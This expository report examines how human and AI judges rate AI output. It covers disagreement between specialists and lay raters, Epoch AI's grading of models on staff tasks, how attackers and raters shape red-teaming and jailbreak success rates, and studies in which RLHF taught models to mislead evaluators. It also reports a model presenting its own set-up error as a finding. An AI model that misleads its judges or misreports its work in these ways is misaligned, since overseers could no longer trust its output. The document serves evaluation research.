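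Another problem with most approval ratings is that users know which product they are rating. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people an AI model to work with and told some of them that it was a better or worse model than it was. Before using it, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the people who expected a better model had weaker models on average. High expectations of a particular product can therefore raise its rating, while high standards for AI in general lower it. Unnamed reference answers would correct for the general standards but not for a change in the product's reputation.

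A company may still want the uncorrected figure. If its customers now need more from a chatbot than they did two years ago, their dissatisfaction is real, whether or not the chatbot has changed. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

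## Specialists and lay people rating the same work

Researchers can test whether specialists and lay people have different standards by giving both groups the same work to rate. If the ratings differ, the specialists may have noticed errors that lay people lack the training to see. The groups may also want different things from the work, or the lay people may have rated it less carefully.

When specialists and lay judges disagree, the right response depends on why. Adding more lay judges reduces the effect of careless ratings, but it does not reveal errors that none of them can see. If the two groups want different things, neither is wrong, and the evaluators have to decide whose preferences to measure.

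### Rating empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how three specialists, varying numbers of crowd workers and three language models rated the same 200 text conversations. In each one, one speaker described a personal problem and the other tried to offer support. The judges answered 21 questions from four rating frameworks:

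- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on whether the replies show understanding, stay on topic and are easy to follow.
- EPITOME has three, on warmth, attempts to explore the person's experience, and signs of understanding it.
- Perceived Empathy has nine, mostly on how a reply would make the person feel, such as "validated" or "seen".
- Lend an Ear, which the researchers developed themselves, has six. Some concern good habits, such as encouraging the partner to say more, and others concern bad ones, such as dismissing the partner's emotions. In these conversations, unlike the others, the partner with the problem was not a real person.

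The researchers measured agreement between two judges with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between their scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when judges always give the same rating and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Quality rated | Specialists with each other | Specialists with the AI model | Specialists with crowd workers |
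|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging the partner to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing the partner's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The specialists agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Crowd workers usually disagreed with the specialists much more than the specialists disagreed with each other. Warmth was an exception, perhaps because people need little training to recognise it.

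The AI model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) seems to match the specialists, but the comparison slightly favours it. The first column compares individual specialists with each other, whereas Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three specialists' ratings, which is steadier than any one specialist's. Crowd workers had the same advantage and still did badly.

In Lend an Ear, specialists and crowd workers disagreed most strikingly about dismissive replies. In 48% of the conversations where the specialists found the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the partner's emotions or showed understanding. No two specialists disagreed in this way. One reply began by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The specialists considered this dismissive because it treated the partner's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Of four crowd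 workers, one agreed, one saw validation, one saw understanding and one saw encouragement to say more.

A figure close to 48% could arise even if each crowd worker had only a 20% chance of missing the problem. Three crowd workers typically rated each conversation, so at least one would miss it in 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of conversations. The 48% is also imprecise, because Lend an Ear had only 50 conversations and the specialists found only some of the replies dismissive.

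The AI model was only slightly better than the crowd workers at recognising dismissal (0.17 against 0.12). A company that used the model to check a companion chatbot could find good overall agreement with specialists and still miss many of the replies that worried the specialists most.

### Missed errors and different tastes

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the specialists on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest the crowd workers gave credit for good intentions, while the specialists looked at what the reply did.

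But some evidence favours the crowd. For part of the Perceived Empathy data, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine qualities, the crowd workers' ratings were closer to theirs (median κ of 0.33) than the specialists' were (0.11). If the aim is to predict whether a reply will comfort someone, the crowd workers may have been the better judges. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd workers and the people who received the replies may simply have been generous raters, which would make their ratings similar even without any shared insight.

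This ambiguity is hard to remove because comfort depends partly on how the recipient feels, whereas medical accuracy does not. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers. An AI system had written the rest, which physicians had sorted by accuracy. The participants rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

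Judging literary quality is similar to judging empathy, since readers can reasonably want different things from a story. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages in the styles of well-known authors, written either by people trained in creative writing programmes or by AI systems. Readers did not know which were which. When the AI systems had only a prompt to work from, trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, but lay readers did not share that preference.

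The researchers then fine-tuned an OpenAI model by training it further on the authors' own books. Both groups now preferred the AI passages. The researchers' analysis suggests that fine-tuning changed the trained writers' verdicts largely by removing AI habits such as clichés. The trained writers had apparently objected to these flaws, which bothered lay readers less, rather than to AI writing as such. The gap between specialists and lay people therefore depends partly on the AI system, and an evaluator who finds a large gap with one model cannot assume that the next will produce the same gap.

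### A crowd that matched a specialist

Lay judges sometimes agree closely with a specialist. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to identify hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A specialist then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers. The specialist agreed with the majority of workers on 88.3% of these comments, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous.

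The 88.3% corresponds to a κ of 0.73. With only two possible labels, kappa compares the actual rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. Two judges who applied the labels as often as these did, but at random, would agree on about 57% of comments:

κ = (0.883 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.73

Individual workers agreed less with each other (average κ of 0.47) than with the specialist (0.65). We would expect this if the workers were roughly right but made different mistakes, which a majority vote could cancel out.

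Several features of the task probably helped. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight workers proficient in German and kept six after a qualification test. The workers answered two simple questions about each comment, whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement had been very low (κ = 0.175) in an earlier pilot that asked a single overall question. The task may require little expertise beyond knowledge of the language and the country's politics, which ordinary German speakers already have.

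The comparison used just one specialist, so we can't tell whether another would have agreed with the workers as often. With only 120 comments, the 95% confidence interval for the main figure runs from about 81% to 93%.

### When specialists disagree with each other

When a lay person disagrees with a specialist, that is weak evidence that the lay person is wrong if another specialist would also have disagreed with that specialist. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with texts from two political science studies, one on climate security and one on fiscal policy. From each study, they chose the 10 texts on which 13 language models agreed most and the 10 on which the models agreed least. Five political scientists who worked on these topics then labelled the texts for their own study.

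The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so expertise did little to settle the hard cases. The 40 texts came from these two extremes, so specialists would probably agree at a rate between 60% and 93% on an ordinary sample.

On the easy texts, crowd workers agreed with each other much less than the specialists did. Since the specialists nearly all gave the same answer, ambiguity can't explain much of the workers' disagreement. Carelessness or trouble following the instructions is a more likely cause. On the hard texts, the specialists themselves were divided, so the same amount of disagreement among crowd workers would be much weaker evidence of how well they judge.

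Clearer instructions can reduce ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for a task about how presidents' advisers discussed an adversary's domestic politics, adding definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers, all PhD students, rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa.

Specialists can't always put their standards into words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine specialists from language-technology research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The specialists described their criteria, and the researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each person's scores. When the model already had information about a specialist's background, adding that person's criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine and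 more accurate for one.

The model may have been too weak to use the criteria, and some of the criteria may have been rationalisations, since the specialists wrote them after scoring. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that lay judges with a specialist's checklist will judge as the specialist would. It also means "expert-rated" is an incomplete description of a score, because a different panel with equally good credentials might value different things, particularly when judges have to guess at something like the size of a future market.

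### What averaging repairs

Evaluators often hope to make up for the weaknesses of lay judges by averaging many ratings. Suppose each lay rating differs from the specialists' standard in two ways. All lay judges share a bias b, and each judge also makes a random error with a standard deviation of σ. The typical error of an average of n ratings is then:

√(b² + σ²/n)

In a hypothetical example, lay judges might rate replies 0.8 points too high on average on a five-point scale, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point.

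| Lay judges per reply | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 points |
| 3 | 0.99 points |
| 10 | 0.86 points |
| 100 | 0.81 points |

The first few extra judges cancel out much of the random error. After that, almost all the remaining error comes from the bias the judges share, which adding more similar judges will not reduce.

A majority vote has the same limitation. If each lay judge has a 60% chance of spotting a flaw and they judge independently, the majority of 11 will spot it 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will spot it 25% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. The German workers seem to have been in the first situation on most comments, while the lay readers of inaccurate medical answers were probably closer to the second.

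In the empathy study, the average crowd rating still agreed with the specialists less than the specialists agreed with each other. Kumar and colleagues conclude that averaging does not eliminate the difference. But Lend an Ear typically had only three crowd ratings per conversation. Averaging three ratings leaves a third of the random variance, so the average from a panel of 20 might have agreed more closely with the specialists.

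The crowd workers' higher ratings are better evidence of a shared bias, because random errors should mostly cancel out over hundreds of ratings. Carelessness could still explain part of the difference, because if the right score is usually 1 out of 5, most mistakes will raise the average. An evaluator could check by including some excellent replies, which careless judges would rate too low but generous judges would not.

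A shared bias also matters less for some purposes than for others. If two groups' scores have the same spread s and a correlation r, but their averages differ by d, weighted kappa is:

κ = r / (1 + d²/2s²)

If crowd workers scored every reply exactly one point higher than specialists did, the two groups would agree perfectly about which replies were better, but κ would be only 0.67 if each group's scores had a standard deviation of one point. The crowd workers' low κ therefore partly reflects more generous scoring. Scoring every reply higher by the same amount would not change which of two chatbots ranked first, but it could make a poor chatbot appear to meet a minimum standard. Rankings are affected more when raters miss a particular flaw, because this helps whichever chatbot has that flaw more often.

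### Epoch AI grades its own kind of work

Specialists should be best at judging the kind of work they do themselves. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

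The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time. Yet on Epoch's own tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that an employer choosing between them by the index would have barely seen.

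The October round, which used earlier versions of both models, makes these percentages easier to understand. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and a single attempt at each task, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score is the percentage of items met on the list Epoch would use to assess an employee's work. At 100%, Epoch would be happy to hand the task to the AI.

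A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job. The two leading models each averaged 65% in October, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier items on the list.

Relevant experience can help judges spot mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who had never run such an experiment might well have accepted that conclusion, but the Epoch researchers recognised that the failures came from a mistake in the set-up.

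Knowing the purpose of the work also helped them judge its presentation. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics but made a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The models were less reliable judges of quality, and in November they preferred their own output to better work by humans.

But the same closeness to the work limits how widely the result applies. Another organisation might accept a crowded chart or care less about original research questions. Epoch's staff also have an interest in whether AI can replace them, which could make them stricter, even unintentionally. Mixing in work by colleagues and hiding who produced each piece would be a good safeguard in any test like this. Graders would also learn how often an employee's work meets every item on the list.

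"None" slightly understates what AI can do because of how the tasks were chosen. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be difficult for AI. The November models also did better against a lower standard. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

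Other tests of professional work give quite different impressions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks from many occupations. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI system's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index began.

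The tests used different models and tasks, so the choice of judges can't explain the whole difference. The standard also matters, because work can be as good as one professional's and still fall short of what a particular employer would accept. For an organisation deciding whether to automate its work, its own staff are probably the best judges, but their verdict may be a poor guide to what would happen at another company.

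## Red-teaming: who attacks and who rates the harm

A red-teaming score depends on which failures the attackers find and which of those the raters count as harmful. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the system is safe, that the attackers were weak or that the raters were lenient.

### How attackers and raters produce one rate

Some replies to red-teamers are more harmful than others, so it helps to sort them into kinds. The reported success rate is a sum of products, with one product for each kind of reply:

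success rate = Σ (share of attempts that get this kind of reply) × (share of these replies that raters count as harmful)

The first factor depends on the attackers as well as the system, and the second depends on the raters or the software that replaces them.

In an invented example, two teams each attack the same system 100 times. The skilled team gets 20 clearly harmful replies and 20 borderline ones, and the less skilled team gets 4 clearly harmful replies and 8 borderline ones. All raters count the clearly harmful replies. Strict raters also count three-quarters of the borderline replies, while lenient raters count a quarter of them.

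| | Strict raters | Lenient raters |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 20 + 15 = 35% | 20 + 5 = 25% |
| Less skilled attackers | 4 + 6 = 10% | 4 + 2 = 6% |

The attack success rate falls from 35% to 6% although the system stays the same. A company that tested last year's model with skilled attackers and strict raters, and this year's with less skilled attackers and more lenient raters, could report a large improvement even if the new model was no safer.

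The rule for counting a reply as a success can change the measured rate considerably. Wan and colleagues had an AI judge score 1,040 replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. The choice of evaluator also changed which of two Llama models looked more vulnerable. One evaluator gave rates of 1.9% for Llama-3 and 4.4% for Llama-2. Another gave 7.7% for the same Llama-3 replies and 3.5% for Llama-2, and only this second gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels showed little difference between the models, at 4.2% and 5.0%, but they all came from one person.

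Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attack success rates also depend on how researchers combine repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Researchers may call either figure an attack success rate, so two reported rates are comparable only if they combine attempts in the same way.

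### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of their 324 red-teamers through Mechanical Turk and the other 17 through Upwork, where they paid $20 an hour. Of the 115 who answered a survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, roughly twice the national share. The group made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people made some 80% of them, so the results reflect those people much more than the full group.

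Some red-teamers were also much more effective than others. Adjusting for the most prolific and the most skilled attackers did not significantly change the main comparisons between models. Random assignment probably helped, because a skilled attacker was as likely to face one model as another. Comparing models within one exercise is much more reliable than comparing rates from exercises with different attackers.

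Adjusting the figures can't reveal failures that nobody looked for. None of the crowdworkers tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

To check the attackers' ratings of their own success, Ganguli and colleagues had three other people rate each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement between the attacker and the three reviewers with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. It reached 0.55 among the reviewers alone.

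With a kappa of 0.49, two raters can still disagree about nearly one in four attacks. If each rater calls 35% of attacks successful, as the attackers did, the two would agree on 54.5% of attacks by chance (0.35² + 0.65²) and on 77% overall (0.545 + 0.49 × 0.455).

Rating some attacks also required specialist knowledge, such as chemistry for drug-making instructions, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know which of their workers had it.

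The rating method affected one of the study's main conclusions. Larger models were no harder or easier to attack than smaller ones by the attackers' own ratings. Ganguli and colleagues also scored the replies from the same attacks with an AI model trained on the attackers' choices between more and less harmful replies. By that measure, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones trained the same way.

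### Raters from the groups under attack

Raters may disagree because some have more experience of the harm in question. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. They had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break an assigned rule. Medical professionals rated the conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers rated those about matters of public interest. When an attack targeted people of a particular race or gender, members of that group usually rated it.

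Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and added their own rating and explanation. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings rather than only the majority's. The explanations showed that some disagreements were about the rules themselves, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks a rule against stereotypes.

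For comparison, the researchers also had people from outside the targeted groups rate some of the conversations:

| Rule | Rated as broken by members of the group | Rated as broken by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

The difference was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Only 17% of these conversations had raters from both groups, so members and outsiders mostly judged different conversations, which makes the comparison less exact.

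Outsiders and members differed in what they objected to, not only in how lenient they were. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot left a user's offensive remark unchallenged. A panel drawn from only one group would therefore tend to miss some of what the other considers harmful.

Weidinger and colleagues also had members of the targeted group make half of the attacks and outsiders make the rest, and found no significant difference in success. In this exercise, group membership seems to have mattered more for rating than for attacking.

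The organisers' instructions strongly affected what the attackers tried. The researchers used software to sort several thousand conversations by topic, drawn from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise, a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and ordinary users who had flagged a bad reply. Conversations about gender and race bias made up 25% of the STAR sample, 4% of Anthropic's and 1% of DEF CON's. Passwords and account security made up 12% of DEF CON's sample and under 1% of the other two. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users had flagged, but no more than about 1% of any red-teaming sample. Differences in writing style may have affected the sorting, but the attackers in all three exercises seem to have spent little time on the topic that users flagged most.

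Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, kept the same AI attacker and changed only its instructions. Across 22,500 attacks, the attacker succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Human red-teamers might respond differently.

### How much raters' backgrounds explain

STAR compared two kinds of rater on one kind of harm, while *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) looked at many rater traits at once. The researchers paid 100 Americans from Prolific $15 an hour to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). An AI model had written the requests, and the researchers deliberately chose many borderline ones. The raters also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

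People who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more often tended to give higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own, though some seemed to affect how people rated particular kinds of request.

| What the statistical model used | Share of the variance in ratings explained |
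|---|---|
| Raters' traits, each considered separately | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the request, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |

The 6.9% partly supports the view that group differences are real, so the choice of raters matters. It also partly supports the view that most disagreement comes from something else, so a panel with the right mix of ages and backgrounds will still be divided.

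The first reading is compatible with such a small percentage, because a trait can explain very little of the variance and still change a success rate noticeably. In STAR, 50% of group members' verdicts and 41% of outsiders' verdicts found hate speech. If half the verdicts came from each group, membership would explain this share of the variance:

0.045² / (0.455 × 0.545) ≈ 0.008

That is less than 1%, yet replacing outsiders with group members would raise the reported rate by nine points.

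The 6.9% also understates the share of disagreement among raters that their traits explain. Much of the variance arises because some requests are worse than others, which raters' traits can't account for. If features of the requests explain 27.3% of the variance, traits and their combinations explain about 9% of the rest.

But even this small share may be too high. The model with combinations used 24 predictors for only 100 people, so some of the fit is probably due to chance. It also didn't account for each person's general tendency to rate high or low, which makes the effects of traits look more certain than they are.

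Most of the disagreement therefore lies between people with similar backgrounds. Some of it may be noise, including opinions people formed on the spot, but much of it seems to be consistent, since some of a person's ratings help predict the rest. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given only the group's average ratings. Part of the improvement may come from learning who uses the high end of the scale.

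PluriHarms covers requests rather than an AI system's replies, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement about whether an attack succeeded. Its results still suggest that when a harm targets a group, evaluators should recruit raters from that group, and that even then they need several raters for each reply.

### Paying people to find failures

In the 38 human red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, people worked for anywhere from half an hour to two weeks. Some received fixed pay and others competed for prizes. Some organisers also appealed to people's wish to make AI safer.

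Weidinger and colleagues paid by time so that nobody had a reason to rush. Payment per task encourages speed, as it did for the Mechanical Turk workers who reused a template. Hourly pay suits raters, who need to read carefully, and lets organisers send attackers to dull or unpromising areas, but attackers then earn the same whether or not they find anything.

Paying red-teamers per finding gives them a reason to keep trying. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise that offered base pay plus a bounty for successful attacks. The bounty on each target was $30 per red-teamer assigned to it, usually $510 because most targets had 17. The attackers succeeded 36.2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% of the time against a version with extra training. They made more attempts per task against the stronger version, so the lower rate was not due to giving up sooner.

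Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding attackers for harms that are easy to identify encourages them to concentrate on familiar weaknesses. An attacker paid a bounty for each success also has an interest in calling a borderline reply harmful, so someone else should rate it.

Public competitions attract many more attempts, but organisers have less control over who takes part and how hard they try. If a system is very hard to break, participants may also stop trying because they expect to earn nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a private bounty that produced no successful attacks in 2,000 submissions. Anthropic continued it with hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged.

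Staff testers know the system well and can keep working on it between releases. That may be why Anthropic's staff found attacks in 2022 that the crowdworkers had missed. But staff testers work for a company that wants to release the product, and they may share its assumptions about where the dangers are.

None of these exercises varied the pay while keeping the attackers and the target the same, so we don't know how much any payment scheme raises the attack success rate. A bounty may also attract more skilled people than a crowdwork site does, which would make the payment itself look more effective than it is.

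### What it means to find nothing

If even one reply really is harmful, it proves that the system can fail, no matter who obtained it. It doesn't show how often the system fails or how easily other people could get the same result. When red-teamers find no harmful replies, that result applies only to those red-teamers and the effort they made.

The tests of Claude Fable 5 show how much the outcome can vary. Its safeguards block requests for help with cyberattacks, and a *jailbreak* is a way to get past them. A universal jailbreak works for most or all such tasks, while a task-specific one works for a single task. Some testers attacked Fable 5, and others attacked the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, protected by very similar safeguards.

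| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, later extended to some tasks with several steps |
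| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting an earlier method, and about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One difficult task and several simpler ones, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours on one task | None |

A report based only on the private bounty or on 10a Labs would have contained no failures. The government testers got past part of the safeguards within hours, while the public needed about 1,000 hours to succeed twice. Skill probably explains some of that difference, but the rating rules also differed. The institute reported answers to single questions, whereas the bounty required completing a whole task. The institute cautions that its testing time does not measure how strong the safeguards are.

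The total hours are also a poor measure of how deeply anyone searched. The public bounty's attempts took 36 seconds each on average. A thousand hours could come from 1,000 people who try for an hour or from 25 people who work a full week, and each of the 25 would have much more time to learn from their mistakes.

A run of failed attempts limits how high the chance of success could plausibly be. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is about 3/n. For the private bounty's 2,000 submissions, that is 0.15%, so the evidence is consistent with a system that would fail in up to about 1 in 670 similar attempts.

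Even that limit assumes that future attackers resemble the participants. Anthropic notes that people in the bounties could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Real attackers might be able to do both. The submissions were probably not independent either, since one person may try many versions of the same idea, and 100 versions of a bad idea provide little more evidence than one.

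Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but does not claim they are unbreakable. Its narrower claim is more useful because it specifies the attackers and the effort.

Automated testing can greatly increase the effort put into red-teaming. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, in addition to testing by human experts. But computing time can't be converted into hours of human work, because a program may try far more variations than any team could and still miss an approach that an experienced person would think of in an afternoon.

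## Judging work the judges cannot check

AI output is harder to judge when it draws on knowledge the judge lacks. A reviewer in a red-teaming exercise can usually recognise an insult or bomb-making instructions, but someone who could not have solved a problem may also be unable to find the mistake in a solution, and can then judge only whether it looks right. Human verdicts are therefore least reliable on the tasks where they are most needed to test claims of superhuman performance.

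### How a score can rise without better work

Suppose a share a of an AI system's answers are correct. Judges approve correct answers at a rate t and incorrect ones at a rate f. The system's score is its overall approval rate:

score = a × t + (1 − a) × f

In an invented example, a new version of the system is no more accurate than the old one but defends its wrong answers more convincingly:

| | Old version | New version |
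|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers that judges approve | 80% | 80% |
| Incorrect answers that judges approve | 40% | 65% |
| Score | 60% | 72.5% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 67% | 55% |

The score rises by 12.5 points, and an approved answer is now less likely to be right.

A large gain in accuracy can also raise the score only slightly. The change in the score equals the change in accuracy multiplied by t − f. If accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, the score would rise by 12 points at the old version's approval rates and by 4.5 points at the new version's. If judges approved correct and incorrect answers equally often, accuracy would not affect the score at all.

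### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could have this effect. In RLHF, developers train a "reward model" to predict human ratings, then train the AI system to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If the raters overlook certain errors, the training may encourage those errors.

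The researchers applied RLHF to two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. They rewarded the second model for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged the output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it.

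| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that judges approved | Judges' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the judges went from slightly better than guessing to worse than guessing. By the formula, wrong approvals account for most of the rise in programming approval. Roughly 65% of the programs were incorrect, so an 18.3-point rise in the approval rate for incorrect programs would add about 0.65 × 18.3, or 12 points, to overall approval.

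The judges don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Its code was harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and wrong programs could pass every test they wrote. On the reading task, the trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing and its answers contained fewer contradictions. Wen and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability, so we don't know how much better professional programmers would have done.

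### A flaw in the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, re-examined the code. The training software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, at least 86% of the questions no longer had enough information to answer. The model answering them therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not assess whether an answer was correct.

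They repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer model and giving both models the full stories. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved as the reward rose, but it did not fall. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, though not all of it.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judging, and they retrained only one of the three models. The programming result may be more reliable, since the software had shortened only about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges can't check long documents in the time available. But a developer who wanted correct answers would at least give the model the whole document, even if judges can't check it.

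The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They may be a better guide to tasks so difficult that raters really cannot check the answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also suggests that the underlying problem is real. It reports that RLHF increased evaluators' satisfaction and also made misleading language more frequent, including vague wording and unverified claims.

### Hearing both sides

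A judge who can't find an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it with questions about science fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. The debaters had the full text, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges heard a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

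People chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with two debaters. In earlier research, people with access to the text scored 89%. In tests with AI judges, the judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

The researchers selected 21 of the 30 human judges they began with, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their choices. The genuine quotations also mattered, because without them a debater could have invented a plot to fit the wrong answer.

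Later experiments tested people on real-world claims and found smaller gains:

| Experiment | Subject | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Unseen stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

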